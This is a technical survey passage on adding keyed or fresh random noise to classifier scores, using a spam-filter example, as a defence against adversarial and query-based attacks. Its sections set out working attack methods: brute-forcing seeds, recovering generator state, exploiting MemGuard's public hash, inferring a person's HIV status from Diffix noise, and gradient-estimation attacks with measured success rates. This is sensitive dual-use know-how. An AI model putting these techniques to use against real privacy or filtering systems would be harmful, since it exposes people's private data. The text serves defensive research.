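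Loginov, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, study how well any method can minimize a function using only noisy values of it. With fresh noise, the error of the best method falls towards zero as the number of queries grows. With a fixed error in the values whose slope is at most M, the guaranteed error is at least a constant times M²/α however many queries are made, where α is the smallest curvature of the function. This limit arises because the fixed error can move the minimum. If the base score along one direction is αx²/2, with its minimum at 0, and the fixed error adds −Mx, the sum has its minimum at x = M/α, where the base score is M²/(2α).

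For the cosine, M = δ/ℓ. With δ = 0.1 and both ℓ and α equal to 1, the attacker ends up only 0.005 above the lowest base score. A smaller ℓ raises this figure, but never beyond 2δ, because the noise cannot shift any score by more than δ. The theorem assumes a bowl-shaped function and the worst possible error. Neural networks are not bowl-shaped and a designer's cosine is not the worst case, so the theorem is only a guide here.

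The length ℓ should probably be close to ε, the largest change the attacker may make. If ℓ is much larger, the noise is nearly constant over the region the attacker can search, so it only moves the threshold a little. If ℓ is much smaller, the region contains many patches with unrelated noise, and the attacker can average over them.

A smooth function also lacks the cryptographic guarantee, because anyone can tell it from a random function by comparing its values at two neighbouring inputs. A white-box attacker can subtract f'(x) from several answers, fit w and b to what remains, and then compute the noise at any input. Adding up many cosines makes the fit harder, but there is no general proof that the fit becomes infeasible.

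Randomness can also be constant within regions of the input space and jump between them. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) discusses a defence by Gluch and Urbanke that combines smoothing with a random partition of the input space and at most doubles the classifier's error rate. If R(f') used such a partition for its output noise, an attacker who saw scores could find the borders by querying points along a line and looking for jumps in the score.

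In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) put the secret into the training instead. They train many two-class classifiers, each on a random division of the classes into two groups, and keep the divisions hidden like a key. Their security proof rests on an assumption that they tested on CIFAR-10, and it covers only attackers who fix all their queries in advance. It therefore does not cover an attacker who follows the slope of the score, because that attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers.

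### Public and guessable seeds

Even without a secret key, a fixed seed protects *MemGuard*, a defence that hides which records a classifier trained on, from attackers who repeat a query. For each input, MemGuard prepares one noise vector, adds it to the true scores with probability p, and otherwise returns the true scores. With fresh randomness, an attacker who repeats a query sees two different answers and can compute p from the distance between them. If p is 0.3, the answer that appears about 30% of the time is the noisy one, so the attacker knows the other is exact without any averaging.

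*MemGuard* therefore rounds the input, hashes it, and uses the hash to seed a random number p' between 0 and 1. It adds the noise if p' is below p, so a repeated query gets the same answer every time. The hash function is public, so the attacker can compute p', but they cannot work out p because they see only one of the two answers.

That reasoning does not account for an attacker who hashes slightly altered inputs offline until one has a p' above 0.99, which takes about a hundred tries, and then queries only that one. The answer is then exact unless p is also above 0.99, which happens when the distortion budget covers the noise in full. Rounding does not prevent this search on two of *MemGuard*'s three test datasets, because their features are all 0 or 1 and flipping a single one gives a new hash. A secret key in the hash would stop the attacker from choosing inputs this way.

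An attacker may also be able to guess a secret seed. Holohan (2023), in *Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy*, reports that people who pick seeds "at random" favour 0, 1, 42 and 1234, and warns that an attacker can try every 32-bit seed even if the generator is secure. For R(f'), if the filter returns scores to three decimals, each score narrows g down to one of about 200 values, so a white-box attacker needs roughly five scores to identify one seed among 4.3 billion. At a million seeds per second, trying them all takes 72 minutes.

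Fresh noise has a similar weakness if it comes from an ordinary random number generator. According to Holohan, 624 consecutive outputs reveal the full state of the Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator, and an attack that took 20,000 processor hours recovered the state of PCG, the default in the numerical library NumPy. Rounded scores reveal only part of each output, so an attacker on R(f') would need more outputs. A spammer who knows the state and whose email scores 0.04 can wait for a draw below −0.4 and get through every time instead of 30% of the time, provided that other users' queries do not throw off the spammer's count of draws.

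Secure generators are slower, by 50% to a factor of 200 per byte in the examples Holohan gives. That hardly matters for a classifier that needs one random number per class for each query. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) recommends using a secure generator, keeping seeds out of code and configuration files, and giving each parallel generator its own seed. Two servers with the same seed would produce the same sequence of noise, and an attacker could cancel it by subtracting one server's answers from the other's.

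### A tampered generator

An attacker may also tamper with the random number generator. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, altered NumPy's generator and measured the effect on the radii that randomized smoothing certifies. One alteration turned negative noise values into positive ones. In a test on 500 CIFAR-10 images, it more than doubled the certified radius for 18% of the images they could compare, and in the worst case increased it 81-fold. A user who relied on the inflated radii would trust predictions that an attacker could change.

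That version is easy to detect with a test for normality. Two subtler versions interfered with the generator less often but still inflated the radius by up to 18 and 6 times. The standard randomness tests from NIST, the American standards institute, detected these only on samples longer than about 100,000 bits, although NIST recommends a minimum of 100 bits for those tests. The attack requires control over the victim's software or hardware. As a precedent, Dahiya and colleagues cite the backdoor that the US National Security Agency placed in a random number generator, which a widely used cryptography library adopted as its default.

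The same tampering would do less harm to R(f'), because δ limits the noise whatever the generator outputs. If an attacker made every draw of g negative, the email with a base score of 0.04 would get through 60% of the time instead of 30%, but the email with a score of 0.30 would still never get through.

A generator can pass statistical tests and still be predictable. Holohan notes that the digits of π pass them. PCG64 passes the NIST tests too, but it is not cryptographically secure, because an attack has recovered PCG's state. Dahiya and colleagues wrongly describe it as secure.

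### Stolen and reused keys

An attacker who steals the key but not the classifier can subtract δ · g from every score and recover f'(x) exactly, even from answers collected before the theft. An attacker who also has the parameters can look for adversarial examples without sending any queries. The key should therefore not be stored in the same file as the parameters.

Replacing the key protects later answers but gives each input a second random term, which the attacker can average with the first. A provider that changes the key every month gives the attacker twelve draws per input each year, and averaging them shrinks the noise by a factor of 3.5. LinkedIn accepts this risk in its audience system, which includes the date in its seed so that the noise changes when the data do.

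If the provider updates the classifier but keeps the same key, δ and standard form, subtracting the old score from the new one cancels the noise and reveals exactly how much the base score changed.

### Noise that depends on hidden data

Keyed noise can itself leak a secret, as it does in Diffix, a commercial system that stands between analysts and a database of personal records. *Diffix-Birch* (2018) describes the system's noise as "sticky". For each condition in a query, such as "age = 37", Diffix adds two random terms to the count. The static term is seeded with the condition alone, to stop analysts from averaging the noise away, and the dynamic term is seeded with the condition and the identities of the people who match the query, to stop analysts from isolating one person by comparing two queries.

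In *When the Signal is in the Noise*, Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018) used the dynamic term to attack the system. Suppose an attacker knows that Bob is the only 37-year-old in his postcode and wants to know whether he has HIV. The attacker asks how many people in the postcode do not have HIV, then repeats the question with the added condition "age ≠ 37".

If Bob has HIV, he is in neither count. The same people match both queries, so all the noise on the shared conditions cancels, and the difference between the answers has mean 0 and variance 2. If Bob does not have HIV, he is in the first count only. The true difference is then 1, the dynamic terms no longer cancel, and the variance rises to 2k + 2, where k is the number of facts the attacker knows about Bob. Here k = 2, so the variance is 6. The paper's worked example has 4, which does not match its formula. As k grows, the spread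 of the answers reveals Bob's HIV status more clearly than the difference of 1 in the count does.

The attacker needs several samples to see the spread, and sticky noise should prevent the attacker from getting them. Gadotti and colleagues got them by adding conditions that exclude nobody, such as "age ≥ 15" next to "age = 23". Each added condition changes the seed but not the group of people. With ten such conditions, the differences are nearly identical if Bob has HIV and scatter widely if he does not.

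In tests on four datasets, the attack inferred the secret correctly for 91.3% to 97.1% of the people it flagged as attackable, with a median of 304 queries per person. A shorter version needed at most 32 queries, covered 55.4% of people and was correct for 91.7% of them. The tests used a reimplementation of Diffix based on its published description. The company had responded to an earlier version of the attack by saying that real datasets rarely meet its assumptions, but the later version uses queries to check those assumptions.

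For R(f'), the superfluous conditions correspond to the blank lines in an email, and the same strict standard form fixes the problem. The dynamic term raises a further concern, because g should depend on the input and the key, and not on anything the classifier is supposed to hide. If a designer seeded the noise with the rounded base score so that neighbours share it, two inputs with the same base score would always get the same answer, and an attacker could watch for when an edit first changes the base score. A bound δ(x) that shrinks with the margin has a milder form of this problem, because the spread of the answers over repeats or neighbours reveals the margin.

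### Errors that stay

With keyed noise, ten identical copies of an email either all get through or all fail, so sending copies no longer raises a spammer's chance of getting at least one through from 30% to 97%. But a spammer who sends ten reworded versions with the same base score still has a 97% chance, and any version that gets through once will get through to every recipient until the provider changes the key or the classifier.

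Keyed noise also gives honest senders an all-or-nothing outcome. Fresh noise would send a newsletter with a base score of −0.05 to spam for about a quarter of its readers, while keyed noise sends it to spam for all of them or none, and resending it does not help. Ullah and Khojasteh argue that fixed errors are still preferable to answers that change from one query to the next. They also argue that nobody can list the errors without the unprotected classifier, but an evader needs only one error that works. Providers can also use persistent keyed errors as a mark of ownership.

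Errors that repeat on the same input are at least easy to investigate when someone complains, because the provider can recompute the noise behind any past answer from the input and the key. With fresh noise, the provider has to log each draw.

| Source of g | Repeated queries | Neighbouring queries | Key theft | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | N repeats shrink the noise by √N | Averaging works, but repeats are simpler | No long-term key; a stolen generator state exposes draws until the server reseeds | The provider must log each draw to explain an answer |
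| Fixed public seed | Same answer every time | Averaging works, and the attacker can pick neighbours with favourable noise offline | Nothing to steal, since anyone can compute g | Anyone can recompute the noise |
| Secret key | Same answer every time | Averaging works unless g is smooth; a smooth g exposes differences between neighbours | Exposes the noise in all answers given under that key | The key holder can recompute the noise; an outside auditor needs the key |

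## Why the random term must be efficiently computable

Keyed noise imitates a truly random function, which assigns every possible input its own independent random number. Designers use keyed noise because they can't store or run a truly random function. Efficient computation also matters for the security proof. Without this requirement, almost anything could count as noise, including the answers of a perfect classifier.

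### Evaluating a random function

A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, has 3,072 brightness values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits in total. Storing a truly random function on such images takes a table with one entry for each of the 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible images, a number with 7,399 digits. Almost no such table can be compressed much, because there are at most 2ˢ programs of s bits, but 2 to the power 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ ways to assign even a single bit to every image. A pseudorandom function needs only a short public program and a key of, say, 256 bits.

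A service could avoid the full table by drawing a random number the first time an image arrives and storing it for reuse. Its answers would be exactly those of a truly random function. If each record holds a 32-byte hash of the image and an 8-byte number, a billion different images take up 40 GB, which is manageable. But all the servers must share one table that never stops growing, an attacker can fill it with junk queries, and a copy of the classifier on a phone cannot access it. Computing the number from the image and a key avoids all three problems because it requires no table.

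Fresh noise needs no table, since no draw has to be repeated. There the requirement is only that the program can draw g quickly.

### Staying among the efficient classifiers

Computing R(f') requires computing f' and one value of g per class, plus a few additions. If f' and g both run in polynomial time, so does R(f'). Any theorem about all efficient classifiers then applies to R(f'), including theorems that rule out robustness for certain tasks. These theorems do not apply to R(f') if g is not efficient.

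A term can run in polynomial time and still be too slow to use. One that took n⁵ steps on an input of n = 24,576 bits would need about 9 × 10²¹ steps, or some 280,000 years at a billion steps per second. The definition therefore also requires that the term take little computation per query in practice. Hashing a 3,072-byte image takes microseconds, far less than running a typical neural network, but a term that the program must optimize for each query, as in some defences against copying, can take much longer.

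### The security proof

The proof for keyed noise shows that replacing a truly random function with a pseudorandom one barely changes any efficient attacker's chance of success. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, use the standard definition of a pseudorandom function, which compares the keyed function Fₖ with a uniformly random function U. The advantage of a test D measures how well it tells them apart:

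Adv(D) = | P(D outputs 1 when it queries Fₖ) − P(D outputs 1 when it queries U) |.

The definition requires this advantage to be negligible for every efficient D, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant c as the key length n grows.

Suppose an attacker sends at most q queries to R(f') and then submits an altered input x′. Let pₖ be the attacker's chance of success when g comes from Fₖ, and pᵤ the chance when g comes from U. The proof turns this attacker into a test D, which can query a black box O that contains either Fₖ or U.

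1. D draws a labelled input (x, y) and gives it to the attacker, together with the parameters of f' if the attacker is a white-box one.
2. For each input z that the attacker submits, D runs f' on z, queries O at z, converts the resulting bits into g(z), and returns f'(z) + δ · g(z).
3. When the attacker submits x′, D computes its noisy score in the same way. It checks that x′ is within the allowed distance of x and that the label differs from y.
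4. D outputs 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed.

If O contains Fₖ, the attacker is facing R(f') with keyed noise, so D outputs 1 with probability pₖ. If O contains U, D outputs 1 with probability pᵤ. The difference between the two is the advantage of D, and therefore

pₖ ≤ pᵤ + Adv(D).

If the attacker runs for time t, D runs for about

t + (q + 1)(a + b) + s,

where a is the time to run f', b the time to obtain g from the black box's bits, and s the time to draw the labelled input and check the result. With several classes, D queries O once per class for each input.

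Suppose f' takes 10 milliseconds and the attacker sends a million queries. D then spends less than three hours running f'. If keyed noise raised this attacker's success by one percentage point over truly random noise, anyone could use the attack to distinguish HMAC-SHA256 from a random function with an advantage of 1% in an afternoon, which would be a major discovery in cryptography.

D answers each query as it arrives, so the proof covers attackers who choose their queries based on earlier answers. The proof by Shi and colleagues for secretly trained classifiers does not cover such attackers. This proof also covers white-box attackers who lack the key. It fails at step 1 if the attacker has the key, because D has no key to hand over. It also gives no guarantee for a 32-bit seed or for smooth noise such as a cosine, since efficient tests can recognize both.

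D has to run f' and compute g itself. If either is infeasible, D is not an efficient test, and the assumption about Fₖ places no limit on its advantage. The conclusion is then unproven and can be false. For example, a base classifier could return 0 for every input that starts with a 0 bit. If the input starts with a 1 bit, the classifier reads the rest as a list of earlier queries and noisy scores, plus a number j. It searches all 2²⁵⁶ keys for one that fits the list and returns 1 or −1 according to the key's j-th bit.

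An attacker can collect 50 scores on inputs that start with 0, where the score is pure noise. With δ = 0.1 and scores to three decimals, 50 scores are more than enough to determine the key uniquely. The attacker then submits the list of scores 256 times, once for each j, and reads the key from the signs, which noise of at most 0.1 cannot flip. With the key, the attacker can compute the noise for every input. A truly random function would have no key to find. The pseudorandom function is still secure against efficient tests, because the attack relies on the classifier to perform the infeasible search for the key.

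The same condition arises in a proof based on digital signatures in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019). The reduction must give the attacker the classifier and fresh samples, so it works as stated only if polynomial-size circuits can compute the classifier and generate the samples. Otherwise, the proof needs the assumption that the signatures stay secure even against attackers who can query the classifier and the sampler.

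The check in step 3 must also be feasible. It is easy when success means that the label of x′ differs from the label of the original x. Under a stricter definition, the label of x′ must differ from the true class of x′, and for photographs D might need a person to supply that class.

The bound shows that a classifier with keyed noise is about as secure as one with truly random noise, but it doesn't show that either is secure. A spam email that gets through 30% of the time with truly random noise also gets through about 30% of the time with keyed noise.

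### Noise that carries the answers

Without the efficiency requirement, the random term could be g(x; k) = r(x), where r(x) is 1 or −1 according to the label that some perfectly robust classifier gives to x. This term stays between −1 and 1, as required. If every base score lies between −0.05 and 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the sign of f'(x) + δ · r(x) is always the sign of r(x). A designer can make the base scores this small by dividing them all by 20, which changes no labels. R(f') is then perfectly robust, but only because the random term, rather than the base classifier, determines every label.

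Whenever a robust classifier exists, some bounded term makes f' robust. The claim that such a term exists is therefore almost empty unless the term is also efficiently computable. In several constructed tasks, a robust classifier exists but nobody can compute it efficiently.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives a short example. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a random one. The task is to distinguish strings of n random bits from strings that the generator produced from n/2 random bits.

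With n = 1,000, the generator has at most 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so a random string lies within 100 bits of an output with probability below 2⁻³¹. A classifier that labels a string "generated" whenever it is within 50 bits of an output therefore almost always remains correct after 50 bits are changed. But computing that label means searching through up to 2⁵⁰⁰ seeds, and by the definition of the generator, no efficient classifier does noticeably better than guessing.

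In this example even ordinary classification is infeasible, so there is no useful f' to start from. Degwekar and colleagues construct a task with a perfect base classifier. They take a function h that no efficient program can predict better than by guessing, for which a random function will do. The two classes consist of strings of the form

class 0: (0, Encode(x, h(x))) and class 1: (1, Encode(x, 1 − h(x))),

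where Encode is an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover the message even if someone changes a constant fraction of the bits.

The base classifier reads the first bit and is always right on unaltered inputs. If an attacker sets that bit to 0, only the encoded part is left, and telling the classes apart requires h(x). A robust classifier with the full table of h could decode the string, look up h(x) and compare. Every efficient classifier without the table is right on half the altered inputs, up to a negligible difference.

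This result applies directly to R(f') when g is efficient. For each fixed k, R(f') is an efficient classifier, and the same attacker defeats all of them, so the average over k is also one half. An inefficient g could solve the task, but only by containing the table of h. An independent random function would be just as inefficient and would not help.

### Terms that exist but that nobody can find

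A fast program for g may exist but take too long to find. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) distinguish the number of examples needed to learn a robust classifier from the computing time. If one of N candidate classifiers is robust, a number of examples proportional to log N is enough to identify one that is nearly as robust. With 2ᵈ candidates, a number of examples proportional to d is therefore enough, but the obvious method tries every candidate and takes time exponential in d.

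They then construct a task where a simple linear classifier handles unaltered inputs. A robust classifier also exists, but any algorithm that sees the data only through statistical queries needs exponentially many of them to find one. Each query returns the approximate average of some quantity over all examples. This large class of algorithms includes gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. The proof does not cover nearest-neighbour methods, though the three authors expect them to fail too.

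The paper on pseudorandom generators replaces the restriction on algorithms with a cryptographic assumption. Its second task uses a generator built on a product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can recognize the generator's outputs, but a learner who sees only examples cannot. Bubeck and colleagues state that knowing the primes gives an efficient classifier that tolerates very large changes.

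Degwekar and colleagues dispute this, and their objection seems right. The primes help to recognize an intact output but not one with changed bits. A classifier that tolerates c changed bits has to try about nᶜ corrections, which is feasible only if c is a small constant.

Their version replaces h in the task above with a pseudorandom function Fₖ with key k. Someone with the key can classify efficiently even after an attacker changes an eighth of the bits, but no efficient learner without the key can do better than chance on altered inputs.

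For R(f'), both the designer's set-up and the evaluation of g must be efficient. The set-up is easy in the construction because the designer draws k from a random number generator. If k instead had to encode something unknown about the task, g could still be efficient to evaluate, but the designer would be unable to carry out the set-up.

These tasks are artificial, particularly the added bit that reveals the label, and they do not establish that recognizing photographs is similar. Degwekar and colleagues prove that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn would yield one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert and underlie much of cryptography. If the task had some further natural properties, it would also yield a weak form of public-key encryption. They would be very surprised if image recognition yielded encryption, and suggest that for natural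 tasks the right learning algorithm may not have been discovered yet. However, their proof covers only tasks on which one efficient attacker defeats every learner, so robust learning could still be hard in a weaker sense.

### Computational and statistical robustness

A classifier is statistically robust if it withstands attackers with unlimited computing power, and computationally robust if it withstands efficient ones. The adversarial risk defined earlier takes the maximum over all allowed changes, however hard they are to find. The computational version replaces that maximum with the success rate of the best efficient attacker, so the computational risk is never higher.

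Garg and colleagues show that the difference can be large. They start from any classifier that has adversarial examples and change the task so that each input x comes with a digital signature and the public key that verifies it. The new classifier checks the signature, reports tampering if it is invalid, and otherwise returns the old classifier's label for x. An efficient attacker who changes x cannot forge a signature for the changed input. The attacker also cannot substitute their own public key, because the key is protected by an error-correcting code and replacing it would take more changes than the rules allow.

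An attacker with unlimited computing power can find an adversarial example for the old classifier and then search for a valid signature. Signatures are short, so the total change stays small. In a second construction, where the classifier must always return a label, efficient attackers succeed with negligible probability, while those with unlimited computing power succeed half the time.

The robustness comes from the signatures, so the method needs a trusted party to sign inputs before an attacker can alter them. A spam filter that receives mail from strangers has no such party. Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification allow anything similar. They also prove that a substantial gap between the two kinds of robustness, for an efficient task and learner, would imply that some problems in NP are hard on average. NP is the class of problems whose solutions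 are easy to check, and nobody has proved that any of them are hard to solve. Claims of purely computational robustness therefore rest on unproven assumptions, as most of cryptography does.

Keyed noise is unpredictable only to attackers with limited computing power. With scores to three decimals and δ = 0.1, about 34 scores contain enough information to determine a 256-bit key, so a white-box attacker with unlimited computing power could search for the key and predict all later noise. If the noise is instead drawn fresh from a truly random source, the attacker can learn nothing about the next draw from earlier answers, even with unlimited computing power.

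### Unequal computing budgets

The proofs above treat all polynomial running times alike. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss distinguish between them in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025, revised 2026). They measure each party's computation by circuit size, the number of logic gates, which roughly corresponds to running time. In their setting, attackers may submit any input, not just a slightly changed one.

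They compare two possibilities. A transferable attack is a single procedure whose inputs every defender below some size often gets wrong and cannot tell from natural inputs. An adversarial defence publishes a classifier and a rule for flagging suspicious inputs. Against every attacker below some size, either the classifier is mostly right or the rule flags the attacker's inputs at a different rate from natural ones. (They call this rule R, but it has nothing to do with R(f').)

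They prove that for every classification task that a circuit somewhat smaller than √S can learn, either an attack of size about S beats all defenders of size up to about √S, or a defence of size about S withstands all attackers of size up to about √S, or both. If S is 10¹⁸ gates, the weaker side has roughly 10⁹ gates, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The proof sets up a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A table represents the game, with a row for each small attacker and a column for each small defender. Each entry is the defender's chance of giving the right label plus its success at telling the attacker's inputs from natural ones. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game has a value that each side can guarantee by choosing its circuits at random with suitable probabilities. A later result shows that a random choice from only about √S circuits is nearly as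 good. Each circuit has size about √S, so together they have size about S, which is why the gap is quadratic.

If the value of the game is low, the random mixture of attackers is a transferable attack. If it is high, the defender publishes an ordinary trained classifier and keeps the mixture of defenders for the flagging rule. A secret coin toss, made once during training, determines whether the rule flags inputs that the mixture marks as suspicious or inputs that the mixture and the published classifier label differently.

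The guarantees can be weak in practice. For a task learnable to 1% error, the theorem guarantees either an attack or a defence. The attack makes every small defender err on at least 10% of the attack's inputs. The defence either errs on less than 25% of attack inputs or flags attack and natural inputs at rates that differ by at least 0.00005. If it flags about half of all natural inputs, detecting a difference that small takes around 800 million inputs of each kind.

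The earlier paper *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) included a third alternative, a watermark that lets the owner of a classifier prove ownership. It also gave defenders the rule of thumb that, against an attacker with computing budget T, a budget of about T² is enough to build a defence if one exists. The newer proof removes the watermark and tightens the limit on how much flag rates can differ. For an attack that causes 10% errors, the limit falls from 80 percentage points to 1.

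R(f') counts as a defender in this framework, and its size includes both f' and g. If a task has a transferable attack, adding an efficient random term does not stop it. Gluch and colleagues give an example in which each natural input contains a bit, an encrypted copy of that bit and the public key used to encrypt it. The true label is the encrypted bit, so a classifier that outputs the visible bit is always right on natural inputs. The attacker encrypts one random bit and displays another. No efficient defender can tell when the two differ, so it is wrong about half the time, whatever noise it adds.

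The proof does not extend to generative tasks, where an input can have many valid answers, so a disagreement between two answers no longer indicates an error. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the gap is slightly less than quadratic. Every valid answer in this task must continue a long step-by-step computation beyond the point reached in the question. An attacker can feed a published model its own answers until it fails, then use encryption to hide the question it failed on. A defender who computes for about √S more steps after seeing the question can still answer it. It is not known whether every generative task has an attack or a defence at a quadratic gap, or whether some classification task has neither at a smaller gap.

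### Efficient terms that do not help

A random term that can be computed efficiently is usable, but many such terms are useless. Setting g to 0 for every input satisfies the definition. So does a term that depends on the key but not on the input, which shifts every score by the same amount. An attacker who knows the base score of one email can subtract it from that email's noisy score to learn the shift for all the others.

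A term can also be efficiently computable and helpful without being noise. Suppose g is the score of a second, more robust network, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. R(f') is then a weighted sum of two classifiers, and any improvement comes from the second network, which the designer could use directly.

Pseudorandomness also rules out a random term g whose sign matches the true label noticeably more than half the time. A test could distinguish such a g from a random function by drawing a labelled example, querying the black box once and checking for a match. The same test works on inputs altered by an efficient attacker, as long as it can run the attacker and knows the true label. A pseudorandom term therefore contains no usable information about the true label. It can make the classifier's behaviour harder to predict, but it corrects a wrong label only by luck, and only near the decision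 boundary.

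## Protection against attackers who probe the classifier with queries

A query attacker has to learn from the classifier's answers which changes to an input lower the score. Most attacks compare the scores of neighbouring inputs, and even a small random term can hide the difference between these scores. The amount of protection depends mainly on the attacker's step size.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

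The gradient of a score lists how fast the score changes with each number in the input x. To estimate it, a query attacker picks a direction u and a small step β, submits x + βu and x − βu, and divides the difference between the two scores by 2β to get the slope along u.

ZOO, an attack from 2017, measures the slope for one pixel value at a time. A full gradient for a 224 × 224 colour photograph would take about 300,000 queries, two for each pixel value, so ZOO measures only some of the slopes before each move. NES (natural evolution strategies) uses random directions that change all the pixels at once, multiplies each direction by its slope and averages the results. SimBA tries a small change and keeps it if the score moves the right way, without estimating a gradient.

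All three rely on small differences. In the running example, with uniform noise and δ = 0.1, suppose an edit lowers an email's spam score by 0.002. A spammer who queries each version once sees the score fall only 51% of the time.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

In *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021), Aithal and Li calculate how badly noise damages the NES estimate. The attacker wants a particular wrong label and tries to raise F(x), the probability the network gives to that class. For each direction u of length 1, the attacker computes

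a = (1/β) · log( F(x − βu) / F(x + βu) )

and moves away from u if a is positive. The service adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every probability. Write F⁻ and F⁺ for the two true probabilities, and v₁ and v₂ for the noise on them.

1. If the noise is small compared with the probabilities, log(F⁻ + v₁) is about log F⁻ + v₁/F⁻. The error in a is then (v₁/F⁻ − v₂/F⁺)/β.
2. The two probabilities are nearly equal, so call both F. The error has variance 2σ²/(β²F²).
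3. Without noise, a is about (F⁻ − F⁺)/(βF), and its square is (F⁻ − F⁺)²/(β²F²).
4. Dividing the squared signal by the variance of the error gives a signal-to-noise ratio of (F⁻ − F⁺)²/(2σ²).
5. Let L be the steepest slope of F near x. The two inputs are 2β apart, so their probabilities differ by at most 2βL, and

signal-to-noise ratio ≤ 2L²β²/σ².

With L = 1, β = 0.001 and σ = 0.01, the bound is 0.02, so the noise has at least 50 times the power of the signal.

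### Predicted and measured protection

Aithal and Li used small networks for CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits) and the larger Inception-v3 for ImageNet. They measured how much a wrong class's probability changes over one attack step and predicted how many more queries an attack would need. Over n noisy steps, progress grows in proportion to n and random error in proportion to √n, so the number of steps needed grows as the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio. Their theorem gives the noise per step as the square root of this ratio, but the result requires the average progress per step divided by that root. At σ = 0.01, they predicted that an attack would need 9 million times as many queries for MNIST, 5,000 times as many for CIFAR-10 and 90 billion times as many for ImageNet.

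These predictions use the mean change in probability, which does not represent the typical image well. On CIFAR-10, the mean is 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the median is 3 × 10⁻⁸. In the experiment, noise of σ = 10⁻⁶ cut ZOO's success on CIFAR-10 from 97% to 21%, although it should have made almost no difference based on the mean.

The table gives a selection of the measured success rates. In the targeted tests, the limits ranged from 20,000 to a million queries.

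| Attack | Goal and dataset | No noise | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Chosen label, CIFAR-10 | 97% | 12% | 10% |
| SimBA | Chosen label, CIFAR-10 | 96% | 44% | 12% |
| NES | Chosen label, ImageNet | 100% | 20% | 2% |
| SimBA | Any wrong label, ImageNet | 94% | 77% | 0% |
| P-RGF (also uses a substitute model) | Any wrong label, ImageNet | 98% | 60% | 36% |
| Boundary attack (sees only labels) | Any wrong label, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 88% |

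The paper's appendix states that noise with σ = 0.01 stopped all the untargeted attacks, but the boundary attack still succeeded on 88% of CIFAR-10 images, using about a million queries per image. However, some of the images counted as successes would not fool a person, such as the few entirely black ones that NES produced under noise.

In tests, rounding the probabilities to as few as two bits did not reduce the attacks' success. This is surprising because two bits allow only four values, which should hide nearly all the small differences these attacks rely on.

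AutoZOOM, a faster version of ZOO, succeeded more often when it repeated every query and averaged the answers. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.01, a thousand repeats raised its success rate from 20% to 30%. With σ = 0.0001, a hundred repeats raised the rate from 42% to 59%, and a thousand raised it to 54%.

The paper's formula for the necessary number of repeats gives no realistic number once σ reaches 0.0001. However, the formula subtracts a correction for a bias that cancels between the two queries. In the paper's CIFAR-10 example, two probabilities near 0.001 differ by one millionth. About 5,500 repeats of each query are then enough to get the sign of the difference right 70% of the time, which is many queries but feasible.

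The test program also made it harder than the theory assumes to recover the true probability by averaging answers, because it replaced negative noisy probabilities with their absolute values. At a true probability of 0.001 and σ = 0.01, a small change in the true probability changes the average answer by only 8% as much.

### Attackers who average

Khan and colleagues tested adding Gaussian noise to the class probabilities as a defense against a query-limited attack built on NES. On 100 ImageNet images, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 73% at σ = 0.01, 2% at σ = 0.1 and 1% at σ = 0.24. By contrast, Aithal and Li measured a 2% success rate for NES at σ = 0.01. The two tests used different code and networks, and the absolute values probably helped the defender in one of them.

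Noise large enough to stop this attack also affects honest users. At σ = 0.24, the largest of 999 independent noise terms is typically about 0.78, enough to change many confident labels.

Noise with σ below 0.001 seemed to be enough to protect against the ZOO attack. Khan and colleagues let the attacker average 10, 50 or 100 answers per query and run for twice as many iterations, but neither change helped the attacker.

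In their follow-up paper, Park and colleagues found that this result depended on how ZOO turns slopes into steps. When they replaced its usual method, Adam, with a Newton solver, which also takes the curvature of the score into account, the averaging attacker succeeded on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Even without averaging, the attack did not fail until σ reached 1. With that much noise, a ten-class network that assigns probability 1 to the right class returns that class only about 34% of the time.

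They also observed that noise made ZOO's progress measure so erratic that the program found no improvement and stopped early. An attacker can remove that stopping rule, so some of the protection in the first paper came from the attack's settings rather than from a lack of information in the scores.

### Small noise on the input

*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) adds Gaussian noise to the pixels, whose values range from 0 to 1, but not to the classifier's output. On ImageNet, noise of 0.01 lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 75.5%. The table shows how often each attack made the classifier give a wrong label within 20,000 queries.

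| Attack | What it sees | No noise | Pixel noise 0.001 | Pixel noise 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | Scores | 74.4% | 50.4% | 10.0% |
| SimBA-DCT | Scores | 95.2% | 68.4% | 10.4% |
| Bandit-TD | Scores | 98.4% | 8.4% | 16.4% |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 99.6% | 32.4% | 8.4% |
| Sign-OPT | Labels | 88.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| GeoDA | Labels | 72.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% |

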